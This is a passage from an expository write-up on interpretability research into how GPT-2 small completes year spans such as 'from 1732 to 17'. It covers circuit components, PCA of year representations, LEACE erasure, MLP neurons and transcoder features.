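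The six drops add up to 185%, even without MLP 11, because the same contribution can be counted twice. If we alter what MLP 8 sends to MLP 10, MLP 10's own output to the logits changes too. That change can count both as MLP 8's indirect effect and as MLP 10's direct effect.

Another experiment suggests that the order from heads to MLPs to logits matters. Hanna and colleagues tested other circuits of similar size in a similar part of the model. Circuits with none of the original heads or none of the original MLPs performed very poorly, because information about the start year had no complete route to the logits. Once a circuit had at least one complete route, each further component it shared with the original improved performance, and MLPs helped most. MLPs 9 and 10 were especially important, as one would expect if they do much to raise the logits for later years.

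### The same chain without altered prompts

Chen and colleagues checked these connections with a method that runs the model once on an unaltered prompt and keeps all attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their values from that run. The method then works backwards from the answer, dividing the credit for preferring valid over invalid years among the components. For each MLP, this gives a ranking of the components that feed it.

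Over 100 prompts, MLP 8 was the largest contributor to MLP 9. For the other connections, the researchers also ranked the components without layer 0 and the embeddings, which rank high almost everywhere. In that ranking, MLPs 8 and 9 both had a median rank of 2 among the inputs to MLP 10. Among the inputs to MLP 11, MLP 10 ranked third, MLP 9 fourth, and MLP 8 only 27th. So MLPs 8 to 10 each contribute heavily to the next MLP, and MLP 8 seems to affect MLP 11 mostly through MLPs 9 and 10.

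The six heads that feed MLP 8 seem to carry the same information, but their contributions differ widely. With layer 0 left out, a5.h5 had a median rank of 2 among 60 components, a7.h10 ranked 7th and a6.h9 10th. Heads a8.h11 and a5.h1 ranked 17th and 18th, and a8.h8 ranked 31st. Among the inputs to MLP 9, head a9.h1 had a median rank of 3.5 out of 55.

The model may still need a8.h8 despite its low rank, because the method measures how much a component contributes on a given prompt, and even a small contribution can depend heavily on the start year. The ranking is evidence for the chain of MLPs, but it can't show which heads are necessary.

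### Does the logit lens give a false picture?

There is a technical objection to the logit lens. The model doesn't multiply the final vector $r$ by the output matrix straight away. It first applies layer normalisation:

$$\text{LN}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r - \bar{r}}{\sigma(r)} + \beta$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the vector's entries, $\sigma(r)$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed lists of numbers from training. The logit lens skips this step. The effect of one component on the logits depends partly on the others, because $\sigma(r)$ depends on everything the components have added. Removing a component changes $\sigma(r)$, which rescales the contributions of the rest.

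The division by $\sigma(r)$ can't turn a diagonal into a triangle, because it scales the logits for all the two-digit years equally on any one prompt. But it can distort comparisons between prompts, and Hanna and colleagues accept that it could in theory affect their conclusions. They therefore repeated the analysis with direct effects, patching one component's direct connection to the logits and subtracting the new logits for the two-digit years from the normal ones. Both sets of logits had gone through layer normalisation, so the difference accounts for its scaling.

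They plotted this check for neurons in MLP 10. The direct effects of the three most important neurons had essentially the same patterns as the logit lens results and differed only in magnitude. The same was true of the ten most important neurons together, whether the researchers altered them as a group or added up their separate effects. They write that the results for the heads and whole MLPs can be reproduced in the same way.

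The difference in magnitude may be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared two measures for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on ordinary text. One was a version of the logit lens that used the normalisation scale from the original run, and the other was the actual change in the correct token's logit from removing a head's output. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the actual effect. In a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, the difference was zero.

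That study didn't use the year prompts, so the 49% may not apply to them, but it is still a good reason to trust the shapes in the heatmaps more than the strength of their colours. The direct and indirect effects of MLPs 8 to 10 don't have this problem, because path patching computes the prediction with layer normalisation in place.

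## How does the model represent the two-digit start year?

Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 small represents the start years in order. The vector that the MLPs receive for 32 lies close to those for 31 and 33, and the vectors for 02 to 98 form a curve. This order would be useful for comparing years, but it is unclear whether the MLPs use it, because the model still did the task fairly well after the researchers tried to remove the order.

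### How principal component analysis works

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, which is far too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of vectors differs most. For 97 vectors $x_1, \dots, x_{97}$ with average $\bar{x}$, the first principal component is the unit vector $v_1$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97}\big((x_i-\bar{x})\cdot v_1\big)^2$$

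The second component, $v_2$, maximises the same quantity among all directions perpendicular to $v_1$. The coordinates $(x_i-\bar{x})\cdot v_1$ and $(x_i-\bar{x})\cdot v_2$ then give each vector a position on a plane. No other projection onto a plane keeps more of the variation between the vectors.

Hanna and colleagues used 97 prompts, one for each start year from 02 to 98, and ran PCA on the vectors at the end position. PCA does not use the years. The researchers labelled each point with its start year only when they plotted it, so any order in the plot must come from the vectors.

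### Years in order along a curve

On the map of MLP 8's input, the start years increase clockwise along a curve. The inputs to the other three MLPs look similar, as does the output of a7.h10, one of the circuit's heads. The output of a7.h8, a head in the same layer but outside the circuit, shows no such order. This suggests that the relevant heads bring the ordered information to the end position.

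The shape of the curve is less informative than the order of the years along it. PCA tends to produce an arc whenever vectors change gradually across a range, because the first component separates the low end from the high end and the second separates the middle from both ends. The arc is therefore not evidence that the model arranges the years in a circle. The clockwise direction is also meaningless, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

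Much of the order is already in the static embeddings, the fixed vectors that GPT-2 assigns to the tokens "02" to "98" before any computation. Hanna and colleagues also applied PCA to these embeddings and found them in order, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. The leading zero may be the reason, since tokens like "07" often appear in clock times and numerical dates, where "47" is less common.

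The two groups have merged by the time the information reaches the end position. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the heads merge them and move the result, but the early MLPs at the YY position could also merge them. A head multiplies the normalised vector by a fixed matrix, so it can bring two clusters together only by discarding the direction that separates them, while an MLP can treat the clusters differently. A map of the YY position after the early layers would help to decide between these explanations, but the published maps don't include one.

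The order in the embeddings could come from how often words occur together in text, without the model learning to compare numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Karkada and colleagues that found similar curves for months, years and locations in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from which words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues attributed the curves to the fact that how often two such words occur together depends largely on how far apart in time or space the things they name are. A model that learns these statistics will place 1731 near 1732 even if it never has to determine which came first.

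Copying would then carry the order through the rest of the circuit. The logit lens showed that the heads' output for 1732 resembles the embedding of "32". If the embeddings are in order, copies of them usually will be too, and so will the MLPs' inputs. So the maps would look much the same even if the MLPs made no use of the order.

Hanna and colleagues had some reason to think that the ordered representation of the start year mattered. They cite a study in which Liu and colleagues trained a toy transformer on modular addition. Its number representations became structured only when it stopped overfitting and began to generalise. To test whether GPT-2 small depends on the order in its own representation, Hanna and colleagues had to remove that order and measure the effect.

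### Removing the order

In one test, Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions they had found with PCA. They report little change in performance, without giving a figure.

For another test they used LEACE, a method for removing information about a chosen property from a set of vectors while changing the vectors as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in *LEACE* (2023), and the name stands for least-squares concept erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the edit in this form:

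$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\, P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ is the original vector, $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors' entries vary together. Reading the last term from right to left gives the steps:

1. Subtract the average, leaving the vector's deviation from it.
2. Multiply by $\Sigma^{+1/2}$, which rescales the deviations so that they vary equally in every direction.
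3. Apply $P$, which keeps only the directions that vary with the property.
4. Multiply by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ to undo the rescaling, and subtract the result from the original vector.

After this edit, every entry of the vectors has zero covariance with the property, so a linear predictor trained on the edited vectors can do no better than one that always gives the same guess. Non-linear predictors may still predict the property.

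Hanna and colleagues used LEACE to remove the linearly readable information about YY from the attention heads' output. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%, which is equivalent to moving 8.5% of the probability from valid to invalid endings. Running the whole circuit on the 01 prompts lowered the difference by 118 points, about seven times as much. The comparison is rough because the 01 test also altered the MLPs and supplied a wrong year instead of removing the right one.

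The researchers reasonably conclude that the ordered information "may not fully explain" how GPT-2 small does the task, but several quite different explanations fit the result.

### Why removing the order did so little

The edited vectors may still contain the year in a form that only non-linear components, such as MLPs, can read. Suppose, for example, that the years lay evenly on a half-circle, from 02 at one end to 98 at the other. One coordinate would rise steadily with the year, and the other would peak at 50 and fall equally on both sides. If LEACE were given the year as a single number, it would remove the first coordinate but leave the second, which has zero covariance with the year. An MLP could then still tell 50 from 98, though it would confuse 32 with 68. The model would need more information than this to do as well as it did.

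How much LEACE removes depends on how Hanna and colleagues encoded the start year, which they don't specify. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a property with two values. The same is true for a property encoded as a single number, so if they entered the year that way, the edit was small.

If the researchers instead entered the 97 years as separate categories, LEACE could remove up to 96 directions. Each head's output spans at most 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small, so the edit would probably replace it with a constant. A score of 64.7% would then be surprising, because the circuit stopped working entirely when the heads' values came from the 01 prompts. So the researchers more likely entered the year as a single number, unless they edited only some of the heads.

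PCA has a similar problem. A two-dimensional map leaves out 766 dimensions, and these stay intact when the two on the map are removed. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a more successful test of this kind, on how a language model keeps track of the number of characters in a line. The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each character count, applied PCA to the averages, and removed the leading components in one early layer. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removing the PCA subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break, as one would expect if the subspace held the character count. Changing six dimensions was enough to alter where the model broke lines. Removing six or more dimensions in the greater-than test would therefore be more informative than removing two.

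The start year may also reach the MLPs by another route. When the circuit passed on 01, the rest of the model couldn't correct the prediction, but in that test the circuit pushed towards the wrong answer. After LEACE, the heads pass on less information about the year without passing on a false year, so weaker routes through other heads might influence the answer more.

The model may also represent the years in order without using that order. The MLPs could respond to each year's vector separately, in which case removing the order would do little harm to the model's predictions as long as the vectors remained distinct. That result would make it more plausible that the model uses memorised answers, but would not prove it.

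### What a score of 64.7% can hide

The LEACE result is also hard to interpret because a model can score well while ignoring the start year, as the example of always answering 99 showed. A model that always spread 90% of its probability evenly over the endings from 70 to 99 would average about 63%, close to the score after LEACE. The score alone can't rule out that GPT-2 small behaves like this after the edit, though there is no particular reason to think it does. Hanna and colleagues don't report cutoff sharpness for this test.

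A model could also do well using only the tens digit of the start year. For a war that began in the 1730s, it could put all its probability on 40 to 99 and always predict a later year. This works for every decade except the 90s. The final digit matters only for end years in the same decade as the start year, such as 31 and 33 when the start year is 32. Cutoff sharpness would therefore show whether the edit had removed the final digit and left the tens digit. A heatmap of the edited model's predictions would be more informative, because it would show which years the model fails to distinguish.

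### Where in the residual stream is the year?

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, later tested the location of the start year in GPT-2 small more directly. They divided the residual stream into subspaces, which are groups of dimensions at right angles to each other. Their method rotates the space so that each vector has a close neighbour within every subspace, and merges subspaces that share too much information. It uses only the model's vectors, so researchers don't have to specify that they are looking for years.

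They then replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with the contents from a prompt with different information, and measured the effect. If the model stores the start year in one place, most of the effect should come from a few subspaces. Huang and Hahn measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and approaches 1 when a single subspace has nearly all the effect. These are the results for the test based on the greater-than circuit:

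| How the researchers divided the space | Gini coefficient | After adjusting for subspace size |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Hahn's method | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| PCA, components in one order | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| PCA, components in the reverse order | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Random directions | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The effect was much more concentrated in the subspaces found by the paper's own method. PCA did no better than random directions before the adjustment for size and only slightly better after it.

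This causal evidence from the model itself suggests that the start year occupies a fairly compact part of the residual stream that PCA can miss. The two uses of PCA are not equivalent, though, because Hanna and colleagues fitted PCA specifically to year prompts, which should have made the year easier to find. Huang and Hahn also tested where the information is, not whether the order of the years matters. Researchers could now run a more precise test than either of the original ones by removing or reordering the years within the important subspaces.

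### Digits and repeating patterns

A two-dimensional plot that shows the years in order may also hide other ways the model encodes them. GPT-2 small receives "32" as a single token, not as separate digits, but it could still learn that 32 and 42 end in the same digit. Levy and Geva argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) that language models represent numbers by their digits.

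Fu and colleagues found the last digit in GPT-2 small's embeddings. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the remainder after dividing a number by 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on. The probes used 819 numbers below 1,000 that have a single token in GPT-2. The researchers scored them with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

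$T$ is the divisor, which is also the number of possible remainders. A kappa of 0% means chance performance and 100% means perfect classification. For GPT-2 small, the probes reached a kappa of 99.9% for division by 10, 99.4% for division by 2 and 98.5% for division by 5. They were at chance for division by 3 and 7. This pattern is consistent with the model representing the last digit, which determines a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 but not by 3 or 7.

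The last two digits also remain readable in longer numbers. When Fu and colleagues probed the middle layers of GPT-2 small at the last token of numbers up to 999,999, the kappa for division by 100 was 99.8%. Probes show only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

There is causal evidence that models use the last digit in a related task. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn one item in a sequence into the next, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They found such heads in several model families, including GPT-2 small, but examined one head in Pythia-1.4B most closely. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a vector into a small number of features, they found ten features that correspond to the last digits 0 to 9. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "February" and "second".

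In a test of these features, subtracting the one for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head favour "eighth", as if it had received "seventh". For the numbers 20 to 29, such edits worked in 89% of cases where the new digit was larger than the old one.

The edits often failed when the new digit was smaller, because successor heads favour later items over earlier ones. In many of these cases, the answer was ten higher than intended. The ten features don't have this bias, so Gould and colleagues conclude that the heads must also use other numerical information. That makes sense for comparing numbers, since knowing that one ends in 2 and another in 1 doesn't tell us which is larger.

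Successor heads get their input from a token's embedding and MLP 0. The greater-than circuit's path for the start year also begins there, so GPT-2 small may use similar features for years. However, the editing experiments used Pythia and did not involve year spans.

### A code that combines order and digits

A model can represent both the size of a number and its last digit by placing numbers on a helix, a spiral like a coiled spring. In its simplest form, the position of the number $n$ has three coordinates:

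$$\left(n,\; \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

The first coordinate, the height, rises with the number, and the other two go around a circle once every $T$ steps. With $T = 10$, the numbers 32 and 42 are at the same point on the circle but at different heights. The height alone would be enough to decide which number is larger, while the circle helps with the last digit of a sum.

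In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a generalised form of this helix in three mid-sized language models. Their interventions showed that the models rely on it heavily for addition and subtraction, and use it to some extent for multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

GPT-2 small's embeddings seem to contain both parts of a helix, since PCA shows the years in order and the probes recover the last digit. This doesn't establish that the parts form a helix, or that the circuit uses it to compare years. If they do form one, removing the two dimensions on Hanna and colleagues' map could leave the circular part intact.

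Repeating patterns in number embeddings may reflect how often people write certain numbers, without giving the model a usable code. Fu and colleagues found that number embeddings repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and that the raw frequencies of numbers in text have the same pattern. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, developed a stronger repeating pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, yet linear probes could not read the last digit from it.

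*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two-digit numbers, is the closest recent parallel to the year experiments. PCA again showed a curve, but the principal components had no causal effect. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by testing how changes along it affect the answer, found a single direction in layer 13 that influenced the comparison. PCA can therefore show a curve while the model uses a much simpler signal.

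That result doesn't directly apply to GPT-2 small, because Qwen receives the two digits as separate tokens and has to combine them. But running the same search on GPT-2 small's heads would test whether one direction carries the start year's size to the MLPs.

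## How does MLP 10 turn the start year into a preference for later years?

Hanna and colleagues found that many neurons in MLP 10 add up to produce the preference for years after the start year. No single neuron can raise exactly those years for every prompt. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the preference, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one. The researchers chose this MLP because its effect on the prediction is mostly direct, so they could compare each neuron's output with the answer.

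### Why one neuron is not enough

An MLP in GPT-2 works in two steps. Each neuron $j$ first computes a single number, its activation, from the normalised vector $x$ at the end position. The MLP then scales a fixed vector for each neuron by that neuron's activation and adds up the results:

$$a_j = \text{GELU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{3072} a_j\, v_j + b$$

The vectors $w_j$ and $v_j$ and the offsets $b_j$ and $b$ are the same for every prompt. GELU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs and rises almost linearly for positive ones.

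The logit lens gives the neuron's effect on each two-digit ending $y$, whose output vector is $u_y$. For start year $s$, the neuron changes the logit of $y$ by

$$a_j(s)\,(v_j\cdot u_y)$$

Only the activation depends on the start year. The products $v_j\cdot u_y$ form a fixed list of pushes, one for each ending. A larger activation strengthens all the pushes by the same factor.

To compare years, a neuron would have to change which endings it raises and lowers as the start year changes. A neuron that raises the endings 33 to 99 and lowers 00 to 32 would be right for a war that began in 1732. If the war began in 1780, the neuron would still raise 33 to 80, which are now wrong. A weaker activation would reduce this error, but it would also raise 81 to 99 less.

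### A worked example with four years

Several units with fixed lists can together do what one unit cannot. Suppose there are only four years, 1 to 4, and the MLP has four units. Unit $k$ has an activation of 1 if the start year is $k$ or later, and 0 otherwise. When its activation is 1, the unit lowers the logit of year $k$ by 1 and doesn't change the other logits.

If the start year is 3, units 1, 2 and 3 are on, so they lower the logits for years 1, 2 and 3. Only year 4 keeps its original logit. The table gives the total change for every start year.

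| Start year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each unit affects only one column, but together the four units lower exactly the years at or below the start year. If all four years were equally probable beforehand and the start year is 2, the probability of a valid ending rises from 50% to 73%. If each unit lowered its year by 3 instead of 1, the probability would rise to 95%.

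Real neurons don't switch on this neatly, because GELU keeps rising once its input is positive. But the order of the years in the MLP's input would make such thresholds easy to build. A neuron would need a direction along which the vectors increase with the year, and its offset $b_j$ would set the year where it switches on. The experiments on removing that order didn't settle whether MLP 10 works this way.

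A perfect step at each of the 97 start years would take nearly as many neurons as there are start years, since every row of the heatmap has a different shape. A rough preference for later years can take far fewer. Suppose, for another invented example, that one neuron always lowers each ending $y$ by $y^2/100$, and a second raises it by $2(s+10)y/100$, so that its activation grows with the start year. Together they change the logit by

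$$\frac{2(s+10)\,y - y^2}{100} = \frac{(s+10)^2}{100} - \frac{(y-s-10)^2}{100}$$

The first term on the right is the same for every ending, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The second produces a smooth peak ten years after the start year. If nothing else affected the logits, about 91% of the probability would be on valid endings for most start years, giving a probability difference of about 82%, almost the same as GPT-2 small's average. But the cutoff sharpness would be only about 0.8%, compared with 6.0% for the model. A few neurons are therefore enough to produce a high probability difference, but a sharp cutoff at the start year is much harder to produce with so few.

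### What the neurons in MLP 10 do

To find the neurons that matter, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct connection from each of the 3,072 neurons to the logits, one at a time. Most neurons had almost no effect.

The rest of the MLP may still matter. Thousands of very small contributions can add up, and patching with the 01 prompts misses any neuron that favours later years regardless of the start year.

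The researchers then drew a logit lens heatmap for each of the leading neurons. None of the three most important neurons has the triangle that MLP 10 has as a whole. Three of the top ten show how varied the patterns are:

- The third most important neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the others.
- The fourth raises later endings for every start year from 02 to 98. Since patching it changed the score, its activation is presumably different when the start year is 01.
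- The tenth lowers all endings when the start year is in roughly the last ten years of the century, when few valid endings remain.

The tenth neuron's pattern is the least like a comparison. If it lowers all two-digit endings equally, it moves probability to other tokens without making later years more likely relative to earlier ones.

When Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the top ten neurons, they got an imperfect triangle. With the top 100 or 200, the contribution consistently rises between the start year and the year after it. Since 200 neurons are only 6.5% of the MLP, a small part of it can reproduce the main pattern. The researchers studied only MLP 10 closely, but they report that the other MLPs also spread the comparison over several neurons.

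These heatmaps show what the leading neurons add to the logits, but not how well GPT-2 small would do with only those neurons, or why each one is active for some start years and not others. Later researchers used transcoders to study both questions.

### How a transcoder works

Transcoders imitate an MLP with features that should be easier to interpret than its neurons, which are often active for many unrelated things. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder takes the same input $x$ as the MLP and computes

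$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of $z(x)$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines how active it is, and its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, determines what it adds to the output. The features far outnumber the residual stream's dimensions. One of the transcoders for GPT-2 small has more than 21,000 features, compared with 3,072 neurons in an MLP.

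Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 \; + \; \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The second adds up the activations, so that the transcoder learns to use only a few features for each token. A larger $\lambda$ makes the features sparser but the imitation less accurate.

Like a single neuron, a feature adds a fixed vector multiplied by an activation, so no single feature can compare years for every prompt. The hope is that a few features can account for what many neurons do, and that each has a simple description.

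Transcoders also make it easier to trace where a feature's activation comes from. Consider a feature $i$ at the YY position in an early layer and a feature $i'$ of MLP 10 at the end position, with attention head a9.h1 between them. Leaving aside normalisation and constant terms, the early feature contributes

$$\alpha \; z_i \; \big(d_i W_V W_O \cdot e_{i'}\big)$$

to the input of the later one. Here $\alpha$ is the head's attention weight on the YY position, $d_i$ is the early feature's decoder vector and $e_{i'}$ is the later feature's encoder vector. Only $\alpha$ and $z_i$ depend on the prompt. The part in brackets comes entirely from the trained weights, so it applies to every text, including ones the researchers never tried.

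### Features for ranges of start years

The researchers began with a single year prompt and traced the most important paths backwards from the answer. These paths led to features of MLP 10, and from there through attention head a9.h1 to features in earlier layers. The tracing treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can't explain why the head attends to the start year.

They then ran the model on 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each YY from 00 to 99, including the years 1700, 1701 and 1799, which Hanna and colleagues had left out. They measured how much the activation of each MLP 10 feature varied across the prompts, since the activation of a feature that helps to compare years should change with the start year.

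On these prompts, the strongest MLP 0 features connected to the most variable features through a9.h1 were those that two-digit numbers activate. The same was true when the researchers ignored the prompts and ranked the connections by weights alone. Only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is good evidence that the link from two-digit numbers to these features is part of the trained model rather than specific to the war prompts.

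For the three most variable features, the researchers compared the start years that activate them with the endings they raise. Each feature responds most strongly to a range of start years. It raises endings after that range and lowers those before it.

This suggests that MLP 10 might use different features for different start years, each raising a different range of endings. Suppose one feature is active for start years in the 30s and raises every ending from 40 onwards, while another is active for the 50s and raises every ending from 60 onwards. As the start year increases from the 30s to the 50s, the first feature becomes less active and the second more active, so the favoured endings shift later.

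Features this broad would explain the preference for later years better than they would explain the sharp edge at the start year. A feature that is equally active for 31 and 38 has the same effect on the answer for both, so it can't make 33 likely after 1731 and unlikely after 1738. Features with narrower or overlapping ranges could do this, as could features whose activation varies within a range. The MLP may also rely on many weaker features for the last digit.

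### Keeping only a few features or neurons

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* also tested how many units the model needs. The researchers picked the 100 features and the 100 neurons in MLP 10 whose activations varied most over the year prompts. For each $k$ from 1 to 100, they kept the top $k$ features, set all the others to zero, and measured the probability difference with the transcoder in place of MLP 10. They did the same with neurons in the original MLP.

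With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features did better than MLP neurons. A few features recovered most of the original model's performance, while it took many more neurons to match that. The transcoder's score dropped sharply at around the 24th feature.

The researchers traced the drop to that feature, number 5315 in the layer 10 transcoder. When they removed it, the sharp drop disappeared. Unlike the three most variable features, it raises all the two-digit endings by about the same amount, and the researchers suggest that this flat pattern may explain the damage.

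A flat pattern alone doesn't seem sufficient, though. If a feature raises every two-digit ending equally, the valid and invalid totals grow in proportion, which would increase the probability difference on any prompt where the valid endings are already ahead. One possible cause is layer normalisation, because a large vector from feature 5315 would weaken the influence of other components. MLP 11 also receives the altered output. Other features may normally offset both effects, but the test sets most of them to zero.

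The drop also shows that ranking by variance can place a harmful feature near the top, because variance measures how much a unit changes with the start year, not whether the change helps. The researchers ranked the neurons by variance too, instead of using the ranking that Hanna and colleagues had obtained by patching, so the test may have left out some of the most useful neurons.

Setting units to zero probably also favours the transcoder. Most of its features are already zero on any given prompt, but neurons usually have a small activation. Removing about 3,000 neurons also removes their average output, which the rest of the model was trained with. A fairer test would set each excluded unit to its average activation and rank the neurons by their effect on the answer. The advantage of features over neurons might then be smaller.

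Even the full transcoder doesn't recover all of the original model's performance. It was trained to imitate MLP 10 on text in general, and year spans are a tiny part of that text. The penalty on activations also favours leaving out small contributions. The transcoder could be missing fine distinctions between neighbouring years, which the researchers could check by measuring cutoff sharpness for each value of $k$.

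### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A more recent method looks for simpler units without training a substitute network. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W \approx AB, \qquad hW \approx \sum_i (h \cdot A_{:,i})\,B_{i,:}$$

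In the greater-than case study, $W$ is the matrix that turns an MLP's neuron activations $h$ into its output. Each unit $i$ uses column $i$ of $A$ to combine the activations of some neurons into one number, then adds a multiple of row $i$ of $B$ to the output. A unit is therefore a small group of neurons with a shared effect, so the method is a natural follow-up to the finding that neurons work together.

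The researchers decomposed the output matrices of all twelve MLPs in GPT-2 small, which gave them 9,208 usable units. They ranked the units by an estimate of how much each one favours correct over incorrect endings:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{average of } \max\!\left(0,\; z_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the unit's activation, and $g$ is the average logit of the correct endings minus the average logit of the incorrect ones. The derivative is how fast $g$ changes as $z_i$ changes.

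They examined the leading units of layers 6, 8 and 10. To label each one, they ran the model on 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, collected the 20 passages that activated the unit most strongly, and had GPT-5.5 describe what the passages had in common. The top three units in layer 10 were:

| Unit | Rank among all 9,208 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| c757 | 32 | numeric/year |
| c627 | 63 | species/name |
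| c481 | 85 | numeric/year |

Two of the three units respond to years or other numbers, which fits the idea that MLP 10 contains units specialised for them. The evidence is limited because it comes from only 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text. Many of the published excerpts are about lobsters, including those for c757, which contain dates such as 1758 and 1795 next to the names of zoologists. The same text could explain why a unit for species names seems relevant to wars and dynasties. A larger and more varied sample might produce different labels.

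The case study also doesn't show which endings c757 and c481 raise for each start year, so we can't tell whether they behave like the transcoder's range features. The best unit in the three layers ranks 32nd, so the 31 units above it must be in the other nine layers. Labels for the units in layers 9 and 11 would be especially useful, because the MLPs in those layers also raise later years.

Yan and colleagues measured how few units the task needs, but in layer 8 rather than layer 10. In one test, they replaced the output matrix of MLP 8, removed as many units as they could without lowering the task score, and counted the remaining connections. Their method left 12,303 connections, while a transcoder with 3,072 features left 184,320.

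Each feature of that transcoder has 3,840 connections, so the larger figure corresponds to 48 features. The sparse units average 768 connections each, so the smaller figure corresponds to about 16 units. The gap is therefore partly due to fewer units and partly to fewer connections per unit, which the method imposes from the start. This version of the decomposition also copied the original matrix less accurately than the transcoder did. When the researchers replaced the whole of MLP 8, as transcoders normally do, their method had a less clear advantage.

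They also warn that their circuits are not unique. A different sparsity level, starting point or text sample could give different units for the same matrix. The labels in layer 10 therefore describe one possible way to divide up the MLP's work.

### Are transcoder features just neurons?

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether transcoders find new units. They compared each transcoder feature with the neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitates. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same direction as the corresponding vectors of a single neuron. Their usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

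The researchers found many such features in 13 publicly available transcoders. Two thirds of the way through the models, neuron features accounted for 38% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on the transcoder. Neuron features were also more reliable than the rest. In most set-ups, when the researchers trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were neuron features. In the model they examined most closely, neuron features accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

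None of this directly concerns the greater-than circuit. The transcoders are for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with at least a billion parameters, and the case studies cover topics such as line breaks and addition, not spans of years. The neurons in those models also work differently, since each multiplies two separate weighted sums of its input, while a neuron in GPT-2 small uses only one.

The result is still relevant because MLP 10 is in the second-to-last layer, and neuron features were common in the later layers of the other models. If they are also common in MLP 10, some of the features for ranges of start years may be close copies of single neurons. The transcoder would then have found useful neurons rather than a simpler set of units. A few features did perform better than the same number of neurons, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility because of how the test ranked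 and removed the neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found a case in which a transcoder did more than copy neurons. For the colour red, Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each also responded to other things, while the transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded more specifically to red. The range features in GPT-2 small could be similar combinations. Researchers could check this without further training by comparing the encoder and decoder vectors of the leading features with those of all 3,072 neurons in MLP 10.

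## Does the same circuit handle other comparisons?

The greater-than circuit also works for some other prompts in which a larger two-digit number should come next, including price ranges. But GPT-2 small doesn't use the circuit for every such prompt, and it sometimes uses the circuit when a smaller number would be right. Hanna and colleagues showed this with eight further prompts and a set of random number sequences. Later studies found that parts of the circuit also help the model to count and to name the next day or month, tasks that don't require a comparison.

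### What recovery measures

Hanna and colleagues repeated their original test of the circuit on the new prompts for which GPT-2 small favoured larger numbers, again running everything outside the circuit on 01 prompts. They report recovery, which, going by the original test, is the circuit's probability difference as a percentage of the full model's. For example, if the probability difference is 80% for the full model and 72% for the circuit, recovery is 90%.

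Recovery doesn't depend on whether the model's predictions are correct. If the model wrongly gives larger numbers higher probability and the circuit does the same, recovery is high.

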